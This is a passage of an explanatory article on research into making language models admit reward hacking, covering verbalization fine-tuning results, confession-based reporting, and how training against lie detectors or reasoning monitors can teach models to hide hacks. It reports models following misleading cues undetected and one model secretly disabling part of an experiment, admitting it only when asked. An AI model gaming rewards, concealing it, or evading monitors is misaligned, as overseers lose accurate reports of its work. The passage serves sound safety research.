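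### Admitting a hack in the reasoning

A model can also disclose a hack in its written reasoning while it is working. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train models to do this before reinforcement learning begins, using a method they call verbalization fine-tuning.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and multiple-choice questions containing a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. The researchers found cases where the cue changed Llama's answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. They had a stronger model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, then fine-tuned Llama on the edited reasoning, which covered two of the seven cues. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Llama for choosing the wrong answers the cues pointed to.

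The measure of undetected hacking is

undetected hacks = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that admit it)

The table shows results after reinforcement learning for the five cues left out of the fine-tuning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Followed the cue | Admitted it when they did | Undetected hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | At least 99% | 1% | 99% |
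| Verbalization fine-tuning | At least 99% | 94% | 6% |

No method stopped the hacking. Training the model to ignore cues worked until the reward favoured following them, and after that its hacks were even harder to detect. Verbalization fine-tuning raised admissions from 8% to 43% before reinforcement learning, and they kept rising during it. The reward depended only on the final answer, so admitting a hack did not lower it.

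The 6% figure makes the reports look more informative than they were. By the end of training, the model mentioned a cue almost every time. That was accurate here because it followed nearly every cue, but a model that always reports following a cue can't help a developer tell cheating from honest work. Earlier in training, the reports' average accuracy across influenced and uninfluenced answers reached 77%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it later fell to 57%. Turpin and colleagues expect a more realistic mix of hackable and ordinary tasks to prevent this, but they didn't test one.

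When the researchers also left three cues out of reinforcement learning, undetected hacks on those cues were 15%, compared with 63% without the fine-tuning. The habit of discussing hacks carried over to hacks that the training hadn't directly rewarded, although all the cues were fairly similar. More complicated hacks may require written reasoning, and Turpin and colleagues warn that teaching a model to discuss hacks could then help it find new ones.

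### Using honest reports in training

Penalising answers whenever the model admits a violation would bring back the incentive to lie, so none of the three methods (confessions, self-report fine-tuning and verbalization fine-tuning) does this. In the earlier calculation, an honest confession to special-casing scored 0.99 and a false one 0.94. If the model were trained on its total reward, any penalty above 0.05 for admitting the fault would make the false confession score higher.

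Applying the penalty only to the answer's tokens wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the update would still favour answers whose violations the model later fails to report. For example, the model might learn to add a comment describing the hard-coded dates as a legitimate lookup table, then repeat that description in its confession.

*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that training a model with a lie detector, which looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activations, can make the model either honest or better at evading detection. Turpin and colleagues advise against training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning, because earlier research found that enough of this training teaches models to hide their reward hacking.

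Developers can instead use the reports to repair the reward. If confessions reveal that a model hard-codes answers for the leap years in the tests, developers can add hidden tests for other years. Hard-coded answers then lose reward whether or not the model confesses, and the reward for the confession stays the same. Turpin and colleagues suggest repairing the reward in this way and then retraining. They also suggest discarding answers when the model is in use if it admits a hack in its reasoning, which puts no training pressure on the admissions.

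In December 2025, OpenAI described confessions as a proof of concept not yet trained at large scale. Barak and colleagues hope to add them to all the company's ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, so that models don't learn to be honest only in obvious safety tests. Other current models may not disclose anything until asked directly. In Anthropic's research on covert sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an experiment and admitted it only when asked to attest to its work.
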